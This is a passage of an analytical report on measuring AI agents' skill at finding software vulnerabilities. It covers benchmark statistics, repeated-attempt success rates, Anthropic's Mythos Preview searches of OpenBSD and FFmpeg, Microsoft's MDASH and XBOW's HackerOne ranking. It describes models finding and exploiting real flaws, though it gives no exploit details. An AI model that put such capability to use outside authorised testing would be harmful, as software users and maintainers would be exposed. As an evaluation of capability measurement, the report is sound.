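Forescout also has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells an AI security product and advises readers to take measures that its products support. Its vice president Rik Ferguson told Infosecurity Magazine that "These are widely available AI models exceeding human capability". The study's main evidence for this claim is one vulnerability that human analysts had overlooked and one model found in one run out of 40. Forescout did publish the result of every OpenNDS run, so readers can see how often the models failed.

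### A flaw that a 12-hour run missed

Negative results are rare in this field because people seldom write about a search that found nothing. Security researcher Eddie Zhang provided one by testing several tools on a flaw in phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses. The flaw had no CVE, advisory, public patch or write-up at the time. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, describes the test.

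Strix, an autonomous agent, failed to find the flaw after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens (the units of text that models process). Leading commercial models found it on only some runs. A model running on Zhang's own hardware found it every time, using a much simpler scaffold that had it review the code one file at a time.

Almost every model recognised the flaw when the review reached the right file, so the main difference was how much of the code each system read. The file-by-file review used 120 million tokens, twice as many as Strix. Zhang could afford this because a local model costs little more than the electricity to run it. The agents in AgentCyberRange had a similar problem when they failed to reach the vulnerable pages. With CyberGym's descriptions, agents can skip much of this searching.

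The test involved only one vulnerability. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-55685 · Phpipam · Phpipam* (2026) lists its severity as Low, at 2.3 out of 10, and an attacker needs access to a programming interface that is off by default. PentesterLab's account also doesn't give the number of false positives from the file-by-file review, which matters because a system that flags something in every file would never miss a flaw. The same scaffold later found an unknown vulnerability in myVesta, a web-hosting control panel, within eight hours. That flaw received a CVE and a patch.

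### Counting false alarms as well as finds

Scoring agents by their number of zero-days rewards them for reporting as much as possible. Conde and colleagues propose a way to score open-ended searches that also counts wrong and repeated reports. Most of the researchers work for Ethiack, which sells automated security testing, so they have a stake in how buyers compare such products.

Their method starts with a list of a program's known vulnerabilities. A language model compares each of the agent's reports with the list and marks every plausible match. An algorithm then pairs reports with vulnerabilities so that each vulnerability counts at most once, however many times the agent reports it. This gives the number of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and missed vulnerabilities, or false negatives (FN):

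precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Suppose a program has a list of 10 known vulnerabilities and an agent submits 12 reports. Six match different vulnerabilities on the list, two repeat earlier reports, and four match nothing. Excluding the repeats, precision and recall are both 6 out of 10. Experts then review the four unmatched reports and find that two describe real vulnerabilities missing from the list. Adding them to the list raises precision to 8 out of 10 and recall to 8 out of 12, even though the agent's reports haven't changed.

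Conde and colleagues also recommend running each agent several times and reporting both the average result per run and the combined result with duplicates removed. The combined result can include many more flaws than a single run if the agent finds different ones each time.

They suggest comparing two agents with Welch's t-test, which estimates whether a difference could be due to chance, and Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between the averages by the typical variation between runs. They warn that a non-significant result from a few runs doesn't show that two agents are equally good. In Forescout's test, for example, Opus 4.6 succeeded in three of five OpenNDS runs and Gemini 3 Pro Preview in one of five. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about half the time.

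### How many models a real test would need

The best evidence that scores correlate with bug counts is still the SWE-Test comparison of five models described earlier, which found a rank correlation of 0.9. A random ordering of five models would match the bug counts at least that closely only about 4% of the time. However, a single run that went well for any reason would have raised both a model's score and its bug count.

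The number of models needed depends on how strong the true relationship is. These approximate figures give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level:

| True correlation | Models needed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 29 |

The figures are valid only if each model is an independent case. Successive models from one developer share training methods and data, so a sample of 14 models should come from many developers. It should also include weak and average models, since the leading models' CyberGym scores are now too close together to predict much.

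For a study to reliably tell apart two models when one finds 50% more bugs than the other, the weaker model would need to find roughly 80 bugs and the stronger roughly 120. GPT-5 found 22 in 431 projects. At that rate, finding 80 would mean searching almost four times as many projects, although newer models should need fewer.

The benchmark runs and the search should use the same scaffold, reasoning setting and budget, to avoid the confusion over GPT-5's two scores. All the models should search the same frozen copy of the code, because otherwise maintainers could fix the bugs found by the first model before the last one starts. The copy should be newer than every model's training cutoff. Reviewers shouldn't know which model wrote each report, and should record false positives and duplicates as well as confirmed vulnerabilities.

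Checking the reports might well account for most of the cost. If 14 models each found about 100 real bugs, experts would have to confirm about 1,400 valid reports and compare them for duplicates. If only a fifth of all reports were valid, they would have to read about 7,000.

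## Repeated attempts, scaffolding and compute budgets

Most benchmark scores are based on one or a few attempts per task, with a fixed budget. Someone searching real software can run the same model hundreds of times, combine it with other tools and stop at the first success. A model that nearly always fails on a benchmark can therefore find real vulnerabilities. Whether the cost is reasonable depends on how much the attempts differ and on who separates the real reports from the false ones.

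### Eight successes in 100 runs

In 2025, security researcher Sean Heelan tested OpenAI's o3 model on ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, and described the test in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*. His small benchmark was a use-after-free (an error in which a program keeps using memory it has released) that he had already found in ksmbd by hand. He gave o3 about 3,300 lines of relevant code, told it which class of bug to look for and urged it not to report anything doubtful. He repeated the request 100 times, without giving the model any tools or a scaffold.

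o3 found the bug in 8 runs and reported no bug in 66. Heelan also counted 28 false positives, which brings the total to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the bug in 3 runs out of 100, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found it.

If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. When attempts are independent, the chance that *k* of them all fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance that at least one succeeds, known as pass@k, is therefore

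pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

| Test | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 3,300 lines of code | 8% | 57% | 99.98% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, 3,300 lines | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| o3, 12,000 lines | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The last row comes from a second experiment, in which Heelan gave o3 the code for all of ksmbd's command handlers at once. It found the known bug in only 1 of 100 runs, so a benchmark that allowed one attempt would have scored it at about zero on this task. But among the other reports from those runs, Heelan noticed a similar vulnerability that he hadn't known about, a zero-day in the Linux kernel that became CVE-2025-37899.

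The table's figures are rough because Heelan's success rates are estimates. Eight successes in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 3.5% to 15%, so the chance of at least one success in ten attempts could be from 30% to 81%.

### The cost of checking reports

Pass@k counts a search as successful if the right answer is somewhere in the output, but somebody still has to recognise it. Let *c* be the cost of a run, *f* the number of false reports per run and *h* the cost of checking one report. The average cost of each true report is

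(*c* + (*p* + *f*)*h*) / *p*

With o3's results on the shorter code (*p* = 0.08 and *f* = 0.28), this comes to 12.5*c* + 4.5*h*. If a run cost $1 and an expert's check cost $100, the runs would cost $12.50 and the checking $450. In the larger search, Heelan put the ratio of useful reports to noise at about 1 to 50. At the same price per check, finding one real bug would take about $5,000 of checking, so cheaper models would barely reduce the total cost.

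When a sanitizer automatically confirms a memory error, *h* falls to almost nothing and a searcher can tolerate very low success rates. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported no false positives in a search of the video library FFmpeg because a sanitizer confirmed the errors. The researchers could not rely on the same check for logic flaws, where a program breaks its own security rules without a memory error.

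For flaws in web applications, an automatic validator can require specific evidence from the agent and then test it. But the designer has to choose how much proof to require. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) points out that stricter validators reject more false reports but also miss more real vulnerabilities.

### Why four attempts add less than expected

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes retries much less useful. Suppose a model solves half of a benchmark's tasks on its first attempt. If it has a 50% chance on every task, four attempts will solve 94% of them. If it always solves one half and never solves the other, four attempts will still solve 50%.

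*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) measured this directly with 250 tasks, each a real open-source project with newly injected vulnerabilities. The agent receives a description of the project's likely threats but no information about the flaws, and has an hour to find and fix them. A patch passes if it blocks the researchers' exploits and preserves the program's normal functions. Eleven agents each made four attempts per task.

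| Model | One attempt | Four attempts, by the formula | Four attempts, measured | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 98.8% | 79.2% | $1.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 98.4% | 72.8% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 96.8% | 73.6% | $0.04 |
| GLM 5.3 | 42.0% | 88.7% | 63.6% | $0.58 |

GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent agent. It passed all four attempts on 138 tasks and some but not all attempts on only 44, so retries helped it little. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had mixed results on 92 tasks and overtook Astra when both had four attempts. Its total cost was 16 cents per task, compared with about $15 for Astra.

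The 16-cent result, though, relies on the benchmark's hidden tests to identify the successful attempt. A maintainer with four different patches and no such tests has to work out which one is right, so consistency matters more there than a high pass@4.

Switching models may help where retrying the same one doesn't. Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that Astra never solved, and Astra solved 17 that Opus 5.5 never did. The top three agents together solved 226 tasks, compared with 198 for the best of them alone. Part of that gain must come from the three agents having 12 attempts between them instead of four, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did not give one model 12 attempts for comparison.

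### A thousand runs on OpenBSD

In Anthropic's search of the operating system OpenBSD with Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues ran their scaffold about a thousand times, for a total of less than $20,000. The most serious result was a 27-year-old flaw that let a remote attacker crash the machine. The run that found it cost less than $50, but they acknowledge that this figure makes sense only "with full hindsight", since nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The search also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40, the average cost would be about $500 each, excluding any human checking.

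These thousand runs were spread across different files. The scaffold first prompted the model to rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, then assigned agents starting with the highest-rated files. A run on the wrong file had almost no chance of finding the 27-year-old flaw, so there were far fewer than a thousand real attempts at it. Spreading the runs out lowers the chance of finding any particular bug but avoids finding the same easy one hundreds of times.

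Carlini and colleagues also spent roughly $10,000 on several hundred runs over FFmpeg, which found a 16-year-old vulnerability and several others. In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview found memory errors that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the kernel's layers of defence stopped it from producing a working remote exploit.

### Longer attempts and larger budgets

A searcher can spend extra computing power on many short attempts or on one long attempt, in which the agent tests ideas and corrects its mistakes. The choice matters most for long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones, its simulated corporate network, until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens. Twelve separate attempts of 2.5 million tokens would use as much computing power, but each would probably run out of tokens before completing the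 task.

On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. AISI estimates that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increases the length of task that the strongest models can complete with 80% reliability from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite was 12 hours when AISI described it earlier in 2026.

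Newer models gain more from a larger token budget than older ones. AISI's estimate that task length doubles every 4.7 months came from tests capped at 2.5 million tokens. Among models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million. A low cap therefore makes progress on benchmarks look slower than it is.

A fixed-budget score understates a model's real-world ability if its success rate was still rising at the cut-off and the people using it can afford to continue. Both conditions often hold in vulnerability research. CyberGym-E2E allowed each model $10 per task, and DARPA's finalists had about $1,000 of model credits per scored challenge, but Anthropic spent up to $20,000 on OpenBSD alone. Agents can also run the program to test an idea, and AISI found that extra compute helps most when agents can check their own work. On a medical benchmark without such feedback,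 every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

### The stages of MDASH

A scaffold can do much more than repeat a request. Microsoft's MDASH has more than 100 agents and divides a search into five stages. According to Microsoft, the first stage indexes the code and uses past changes to work out where an attacker could reach it. In the second, specialised agents scan likely areas and record each suspected flaw with the evidence for it. In the third, other agents debate whether an attacker could reach and exploit the flaw. The fourth merges reports of the same bug, and the fifth tries to build an input that triggers it.

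Each stage addresses a weakness of plain repetition. Choosing targets raises the success rate per run, debate and proof remove false positives, and merging spares engineers from reading about the same bug many times. MDASH also uses strong models for difficult reasoning and cheaper ones for high-volume debate. If one model reports a flaw and a second can't refute it, the system treats the report as more credible.

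Microsoft credited MDASH with helping its researchers find 16 Windows vulnerabilities that received CVEs, and presented them alongside its 12 May 2026 security updates. It rated four as Critical and 12 as Important. Attackers could reach most of them over a network without a password. Microsoft says it had already patched two of the Critical ones in April, so the 16 are not all from one month's work.

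One of those two bugs involved code spread over six source files. The best evidence that it was a mistake was another place in the program where developers had handled the same operation correctly. Microsoft thinks that systems built on a single model miss such bugs because they do not compare distant parts of the code. This is plausible, but it explains two selected bugs and is not a measured comparison between systems.

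Microsoft also tested MDASH on older versions of two Windows components to see whether it would find vulnerabilities that were discovered later. It found 96% of 28 past cases in clfs.sys, which manages log files, and all 7 in tcpip.sys, which handles network traffic. The tcpip.sys result is weaker evidence because it covers so few cases. A system that finds only 60% of such vulnerabilities on average would still have about a 3% chance of finding all seven.

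Hindsight may also have raised the recall figures. Microsoft built MDASH's agents by studying past CVEs and their patches, and it does not say whether those included the 35 test cases. It attributes part of the clfs.sys result to a plugin that creates log files in the right format for testing suspected flaws. Microsoft warns that the figures do not predict how many future bugs MDASH will find. In another test, MDASH found all 21 flaws that Microsoft had planted in a device driver, with no false positives. The driver was unpublished, so MDASH could not have relied on published answers in that test.

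### How much of the score belongs to the model

MDASH first scored 88.45% on CyberGym, about five points more than Mythos Preview on its own, although MDASH used only generally available models. CyberGym results contradict TrendAI's broader claim that a better model adds a few percentage points on security tasks while a better system adds 50. Models on their own gained 65 points in the ten months to April 2026. TrendAI's AESIR system beat its main model, Claude Opus 4.6, by only about 30 points, even with help from six other models.

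Better models clearly matter, especially for exploitation. Carlini and colleagues tested different models with the same scaffold, running each one once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects. They graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level severity scale. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels and reached the highest level, full control of the program's execution, on ten targets.

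Microsoft reran the CyberGym tasks that MDASH had missed in June. Changing only the scanning and debating models to newer ones let MDASH solve 19 of them, and a newer model for building proofs added only two to four more. Some of the 19 may be due to retrying, because a second attempt at failed tasks will usually solve some by luck. Microsoft did not report a rerun with the original models, which would have helped separate the two effects.

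According to TrendAI, nearly a third of the tasks AESIR solved needed no AI calls and took under two minutes each, compared with about 18 minutes and $6 for an AI agent. However, the fuzzer often started from inputs that had worked on related bugs, so some of these solutions may have relied indirectly on AI, through inputs that agents produced in earlier rounds.

An engineered system's score overstates the ability of the model alone when other tools solve some of the tasks, when the score combines the successes of several models, or when developers have had many rounds to adapt the system to a fixed set of tasks. All three apply to AESIR. Some of that engineering should still be useful outside the benchmark, since file ranking, debate and fuzzing work on any project. Stored solutions to CyberGym tasks are most useful on the benchmark's 188 projects and probably help much less on unfamiliar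 code.

### Small models and Mythos's best-known bugs

Aisle, the company behind the OpenSSL finds of January 2026, tested whether small, cheap models could recognise the bugs that Anthropic had used to present Mythos Preview. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving eight models the single FreeBSD function that contained a 17-year-old flaw and explaining the function's role and where its data came from. All eight recognised the flaw, each from a single request. The smallest had 3.6 billion active parameters and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

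The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. Only one of the eight models identified the full chain of errors, and another classified the code as robust. Fort concludes that a security company's advantage lies more in its system than in its model. Aisle sells such a system, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that the small models had been told which code to examine and given hints about the type of bug. Fort had also stated this limit, and wrote that the test did not show small models could find and exploit the flaw from start to finish. The limit is serious because o3's success rate fell from 8% to 1% when Heelan increased the code from 3,300 lines to 12,000, and an operating system has millions of lines.

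In a follow-up test, Fort gave six models the FreeBSD function before and after the official fix, and ran each model three times on each version. The models reported the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty version, but they also reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs on the fixed version. If a system scanned 10,000 functions, 10 of them vulnerable, even a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 500 false reports alongside the 10 real ones. The rate in Fort's test would produce more than 6,600. The rate in practice is probably lower, because most functions look less suspicious than one that has just been repaired.

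Aisle answered the first objection with nano-analyzer, a simple program that scans a whole codebase without being told where to look. Aisle's *System Over Model* reports that the program repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw with models as small as the one in the first test, and found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar independently tried to reproduce the result by running the program on about 50 files with two openly available models. Both at first appeared to miss the flaw, but a rerun cast doubt on that conclusion.

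Small models can evidently recognise some serious bugs once a system has narrowed the search, so part of the ability that seemed special to Mythos Preview is widely available. The evidence that small models can exploit such bugs is much weaker. Mythos Preview wrote a working attack on the FreeBSD flaw, but the small models only described how one might work, and Fort did not run their suggestions.

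### What people still contribute

Heelan made o3's task easier by choosing which part of Linux to search, which code to include and which class of bug to look for. Carlini and colleagues say Mythos Preview found almost all of its vulnerabilities without human help after the first prompt. Anthropic's staff still selected the projects and built the scaffold, and the company hired security professionals to check reports before they went to maintainers. In some browser attacks, the researchers also worked with the model to make an exploit more serious.

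Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reports similar experiences among early users of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Palo Alto Networks had a false positive rate of about 30%, which fell as it gave the models more information about its own products. XBOW found Mythos Preview very good at reading source code but less good at judging whether an exploit was valid. Cisco got better results by requiring models to make claims that its system could check, and having the system check them, than by telling models to be careful. All three companies sell security products or services, so they have some interest in concluding that models need expert support.

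There is some evidence that less expertise is enough. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious vulnerabilities overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. Carlini and colleagues do not say how many such requests failed. The engineers also had access to the scaffolds and budget of Anthropic, which built the model.

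While reading o3's report on the new vulnerability, Heelan realised that the fix he had proposed for the earlier one was inadequate. o3 had made the same mistake in some of its reports on the earlier bug, but had identified the problem in others. In theory, he could have written a better fix by using o3 from the start. He doubted that he would have, because with so many false positives he might not have read each report carefully enough to notice the problem.

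## Autonomous agents on bug bounty leaderboards

In a bug bounty, an organisation invites outside researchers to look for vulnerabilities in its systems and pays for the reports it accepts. The organisation, not the builder of an AI agent, decides which of the agent's reports are valid. HackerOne, a large bounty platform, ranks researchers by the outcomes of their reports. In June 2025, the security company XBOW announced that its agent had reached first place in HackerOne's US ranking. The agent needed many organisations to accept its reports, but its rank also depended on where it searched and how HackerOne awards points.

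### How a report earns points

Many organisations on HackerOne run unpaid vulnerability disclosure programmes (VDPs), which give outsiders a permitted way to report flaws. The *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) by pwnkit, which makes an AI testing tool, found that 298 of the 590 programmes visible to one researcher account in May 2026 were unpaid.

Researchers can earn "reputation" points from both kinds of programme, although one class of unpaid programme, called Essential VDPs, gives none. HackerOne's *Reputation* sets out the current rules, which may differ from those of 2025:

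| Outcome of a report | Points |
|---|---|
| Triaged or resolved | +7 |
| Duplicate of a report that the programme resolves | usually +2 |
| Informative, or withdrawn by the researcher | 0 |
| Not applicable | −5 |
| Spam | −10 |
| Bounty paid, depending on its size | a further +10 to +50 |

HackerOne's *Report States* defines some of these labels. "Triaged" means someone has confirmed the flaw and passed it on for repair, and "resolved" means the organisation has fixed it. An "informative" report contains valid information that requires no action, often because the system was outside the programme's scope or the organisation accepts the risk. "Not applicable" means the report contains no valid, reproducible problem.

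An accepted report earns 7 points, and a bounty well above the programme's average adds 50, for a total of 57. Eight accepted reports to unpaid programmes earn 56. A researcher can therefore reach the same rank with a few serious finds or many ordinary ones. Speed also matters, because whoever reports a flaw second gets at most two points. The penalties for rejected reports are fairly small. A researcher with more than 42% of reports accepted by an unpaid programme would gain points on average, even if the programme marked all the others "not applicable".

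HackerOne's *Leaderboards* explains that users can filter the rankings by time frame and by paid or unpaid programmes. The country rankings include only researchers who have chosen to list their country, so first place in the US means gaining the most points in a given period among those who listed the US.

HackerOne also has measures that depend less on volume. Signal reflects how often a researcher's reports are valid, and Impact is the average number of points per bounty. HackerOne's *90-Day Leaderboard* describes a separate ranking that multiplies reputation by the researcher's percentile on each of these measures. XBOW came first in the ranking that uses only reputation.

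### From 104 puzzles to first place

XBOW first tested its system on existing capture-the-flag puzzles, then on 104 new ones it had commissioned from penetration-testing firms, which attack clients' systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. In August 2024, *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester*, by the company's founder (de Moor, 2024), compared the system with five professional testers. The most experienced tester solved 85% of the puzzles within a 40-hour limit. XBOW's system also solved 85%, in 28 minutes. The next best tester solved 59%, and all five together solved 87.5%, about three puzzles more than the system.

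XBOW beat every tester on the easy and medium puzzles and came second to the most experienced tester on the hardest ones. De Moor argued that most vulnerabilities found in practice resemble the easier puzzles. If so, a system could do very well at finding real vulnerabilities without matching the best people on difficult problems.

XBOW then gave its agent the source code of open-source web applications, and it found several zero-days. On HackerOne, the agent had to test live systems from the outside, without the code. It began submitting reports there in September 2024. By February 2025, it had submitted 65, including 20 that XBOW described as critical, and ranked 11th in the US. *Welcome, Hackbots*, by HackerOne co-founder Prins, published these figures from XBOW alongside the platform's first rules for AI agents. In June, Prins confirmed in *One of the best hackers in the US is an AI bot*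 (The Star, 2025) that no company's AI product had topped the US ranking before.

The delay between benchmark success and real-world success depends on which real-world event is counted. XBOW was submitting real reports about a month after it published the 85% score, but it took another nine months to reach first place. During that time, it kept developing the system and built software to choose targets, so the delay doesn't measure how long a system of fixed ability takes to produce results.

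### What happened to the 1,060 reports

In its own account, XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, the company says it submitted "nearly 1,060" vulnerabilities. The outcomes it lists add up to 1,044:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged | 303 |
| Duplicate | 208 |
| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New | 33 |
| Pending review | 125 |

The organisations had accepted 433 reports, the sum of the resolved and triaged ones. They had not yet decided on 158, which were new or pending, leaving 886 with a decision. The success rate depends on which reports to include:

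| Measure | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, out of all listed reports | 130 / 1,044 | 12% |
| Accepted, out of all listed reports | 433 / 1,044 | 41% |
| Accepted, out of decided reports | 433 / 886 | 49% |
| Accepted, out of decided reports without duplicates | 433 / 678 | 64% |
| Accepted or duplicate, out of decided reports | 641 / 886 | 72% |

The 49% figure is the fairest estimate of the share of decided reports that described a problem new to the organisation. It understates the agent's ability, because finding a real flaw takes the same skill whether or not someone else has already reported it. Counting every duplicate as a real find gives 72%, which is probably too high because a duplicate may match an earlier report that the organisation rejected. If the reports that the duplicates matched were valid as often as XBOW's own non-duplicates, about 133 of the 208 duplicates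 would be real, and the success rate would be 64%.

The reports closed as "informative" are harder to classify. XBOW says many came from programmes that exclude third-party software or certain classes of flaw, so some of these vulnerabilities were probably real. But HackerOne also closes a report as informative if it has been waiting for more information for over 30 days, so the label doesn't show that anyone confirmed a flaw. Only 36 reports, 4% of those decided, were closed as "not applicable", and XBOW had withdrawn most of them.

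XBOW's post also claims that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners", which is inconsistent with its own figures. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* credits the system with 285 vulnerabilities. This count matches neither the number of reports nor the number accepted, and may come from an earlier date.

The severity figures need similar care. XBOW says that over the previous 90 days, programme owners had classified its submissions as 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. These add up to 885, more than twice the number of reports that organisations had ever accepted, so at least 452 had not been accepted. XBOW doesn't say how many of the 296 critical and high reports had been accepted.

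The share of critical reports seems to have fallen as the number of reports grew. XBOW described 31% of its first 65 reports as critical, but 6% of the 885 later ones were rated critical. The comparison is rough, since XBOW may have rated the early reports itself.

### What "fully automated" covers

XBOW calls all its findings "fully automated", but people worked at the start and end of the process. They helped interpret each programme's rules, which software couldn't always read, and choose which systems the agent should test. One programme didn't allow automatic scanners, so it removed XBOW.

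XBOW's software also ranked possible targets. It looked for features such as login forms and many reachable pages, and grouped near-identical sites so that the agent wouldn't keep testing copies. Human bounty hunters choose their targets too, but few could compare thousands of sites this way. XBOW's leaderboard rank therefore reflects its target selection as well as its ability to find flaws in those targets.

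After the agent reported a possible flaw, a "validator" checked it. For cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run a script in another person's browser, an automated browser visited the page and checked whether the script ran. XBOW's Dolan-Gavitt has argued that such checks are needed because a language model's report of a vulnerability is not enough evidence. Some of XBOW's validators do use a language model, though, according to the company.

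XBOW's security staff reviewed every finding before submission because HackerOne required it. Under HackerOne's February 2025 rules, AI agents, which the platform calls "hackbots", could not act fully autonomously "yet", and a human expert had to investigate and confirm each potential vulnerability. The late 2026 version of HackerOne's *Code of Conduct* keeps the requirement but drops the word "yet".

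"Fully automated" thus fairly describes the process from a chosen target to a drafted report. XBOW does not publish how many drafts its reviewers held back, so the success rates above reflect the work of both the agent and its reviewers. De Moor told CyberScoop, in *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, that the system's false positive rate was between 0% and 10%, depending on the type of flaw, and that engineers adjusted the system when a task took more than 100 attempts.

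### Objections to the ranking

Critics argued that XBOW had won by finding many ordinary bugs. Prins told CyberScoop that AI tools "excel in volume" but not yet in business impact. His example of what they missed was a workflow flaw that lets someone do something the designers never intended. An agent has to understand what the application is for to recognise such a flaw. Casey Ellis, founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, said that the flaws these agents find vary widely in severity but are relatively easy to test for and confirm automatically.

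CyberScoop also reported that XBOW had a reputation score of about 17. HackerOne accounts start with a reputation of 100, so the figure is almost certainly Impact, which runs from 0 to 50 according to HackerOne's *Signal and Impact*. A bounty above the programme's average earns at least 25 points and a smaller one earns 10 or 15, so an average of 17 implies that fewer than half of XBOW's bounties were above average. De Moor rejected the claim that the finds were simple and promised to publish more complex examples. XBOW had already pointed to a previously unknown flaw in a Palo Alto Networks remote-access product that affected more than 2,000 machines.

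Another objection was that HackerOne has many easy targets. In the Hacker News discussion *XBOW, an autonomous penetration tester, has reached the top spot on HackerOne*, the user hinterlands argued that most programmes pay little and don't attract the best researchers. XBOW's figures partly support this, because it says the 303 triaged reports came mostly from unpaid programmes that acknowledged a flaw but had not fixed it. At seven points each under the current rules, the triaged reports would earn up to 2,121 points and the 130 resolved ones 910, excluding any points for bounties. XBOW called HackerOne's targets "hardened", but its post doesn't separate results from paid and unpaid programmes.

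Some critics also thought it unfair to rank a funded company against individuals. HackerOne largely accepted this. On 5 August 2025, it announced separate rankings for individuals and "collectives", a category that includes companies with AI agents. HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* says individual researchers still found most of the high-impact vulnerabilities worldwide. HackerOne has an interest in both sides, since it depends on human researchers and also sells AI tools.

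XBOW had faced the complaint that it led only a national ranking, but *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025) announced on 18 August 2025 that the agent had also come first worldwide for the second quarter of the year. A quarterly ranking still covers a short period, which favours anyone who can submit hundreds of reports in a few weeks. De Moor told CyberScoop that XBOW had so far earned less in bounties than the agent cost to run.

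Waisman, XBOW's head of security, said in the same post that the company would stop pursuing a high rank and use HackerOne mainly to test experimental features. A lower rank after the summer of 2025 would therefore not be evidence that XBOW's agent had got worse or that people had surpassed its ability.

### Other agents and their access to targets

Agents from smaller teams have also found vulnerabilities through bug bounty programmes. PentesterLab describes one that Joseph Thacker and a partner, JD, built over five months, with results reported in July 2026. Of its 126 reports, 77 were accepted or still in triage, 35 were duplicates, and programmes closed 14 as informative or not applicable. Those 77 were 85% of the reports that were not duplicates. The same calculation for XBOW gives 71%.

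About 80% of the agent's raw findings were false. A second agent, used only to disprove findings, cut this to around 60%. The share of submitted reports that were accepted is therefore a poor measure of how accurate the agent's findings were before checking.

The agent improved most once it could stay logged in. At one point, it was spending 80% of its tokens trying to log in to websites. Thacker and JD set up a physical computer to keep its sessions open, and the agent began to find access control flaws, which let a user see or change something that should be off limits. Finding these flaws often requires some understanding of what each user is supposed to be able to do, so the result weakens the 2025 objection that agents find only surface-level bugs. By the builders' count, 88 of the 126 finds were of high or critical severity.

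A good benchmark score doesn't guarantee access to real targets. By May 2026, pwnkit put several agents, including XBOW's and its own, between 78% and 99% on XBOW's benchmark. Yet pwnkit had not submitted any reports through its own disclosure software. Its audit of HackerOne's 590 programmes helps to explain why:

| Programme's policy on automated testing | Programmes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 131 | 22% |
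| Discouraged or restricted | 198 | 34% |
| Not mentioned | 259 | 44% |
| Explicitly allowed | 2 | 0.3% |

The classification is approximate because pwnkit sorted the policies by keyword search. After also considering payment, the type of system and whether a programme was open to reports, it rated only 21 programmes as ready for AI tools. An agent may therefore have few bounty results because it isn't allowed to look for vulnerabilities, rather than because it can't find them.

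### More reports and paused bounties

Lee (2026), who runs HackerOne's operations, writes in *Navigating the AI Wave* that bug bounty reports across the industry increased by more than 100% starting in February 2026, and links the increase to the release of more advanced models and tools. Lee describes January as the end of a "human-only" era, although an AI agent had topped HackerOne's ranking the previous summer. HackerOne received a record number of reports in the third quarter of 2026, 130% more than a year earlier.

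More reports don't necessarily mean more vulnerabilities found. The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?* cites company figures of 46,947 submissions in March 2026, up 76% in a year. About a quarter were valid and exploitable, which implies nearly 12,000 valid reports. Without the valid share for March 2025, it isn't clear whether that number rose. If more than 44% of reports were valid a year earlier, it fell.

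HackerOne responded with rules and more automation. Researchers must now verify their identity before reporting to a paid programme. Someone who submits many low-quality or unverified reports gets a final warning, then a 12-month ban, then a permanent one. HackerOne's own AI agents now handle close to half of all reports. They close clear cases of spam, duplicates, and "informative" or "not applicable" reports, so a report can be rejected without a person reading it. Lee says the agents are at least as accurate as human analysts on these simpler decisions, and a person reviews the case if the researcher comments.

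HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund for flaws in open-source software, which has accepted no new submissions since 27 March 2026. Companies' own programmes on the platform continued. According to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, the fund had paid more than $1.5 million since 2012, with 80% of rewards going to finding flaws and 20% to fixing them. HackerOne said AI-assisted research was finding flaws faster and more widely, which had changed the balance between discovery and open-source projects' capacity to fix them. The pause also ended payments for flaws in Node.js, widely used software for running web services, because the volunteer project had no budget of its own, according to Node.js' *Discontinuing security bug bounties*.

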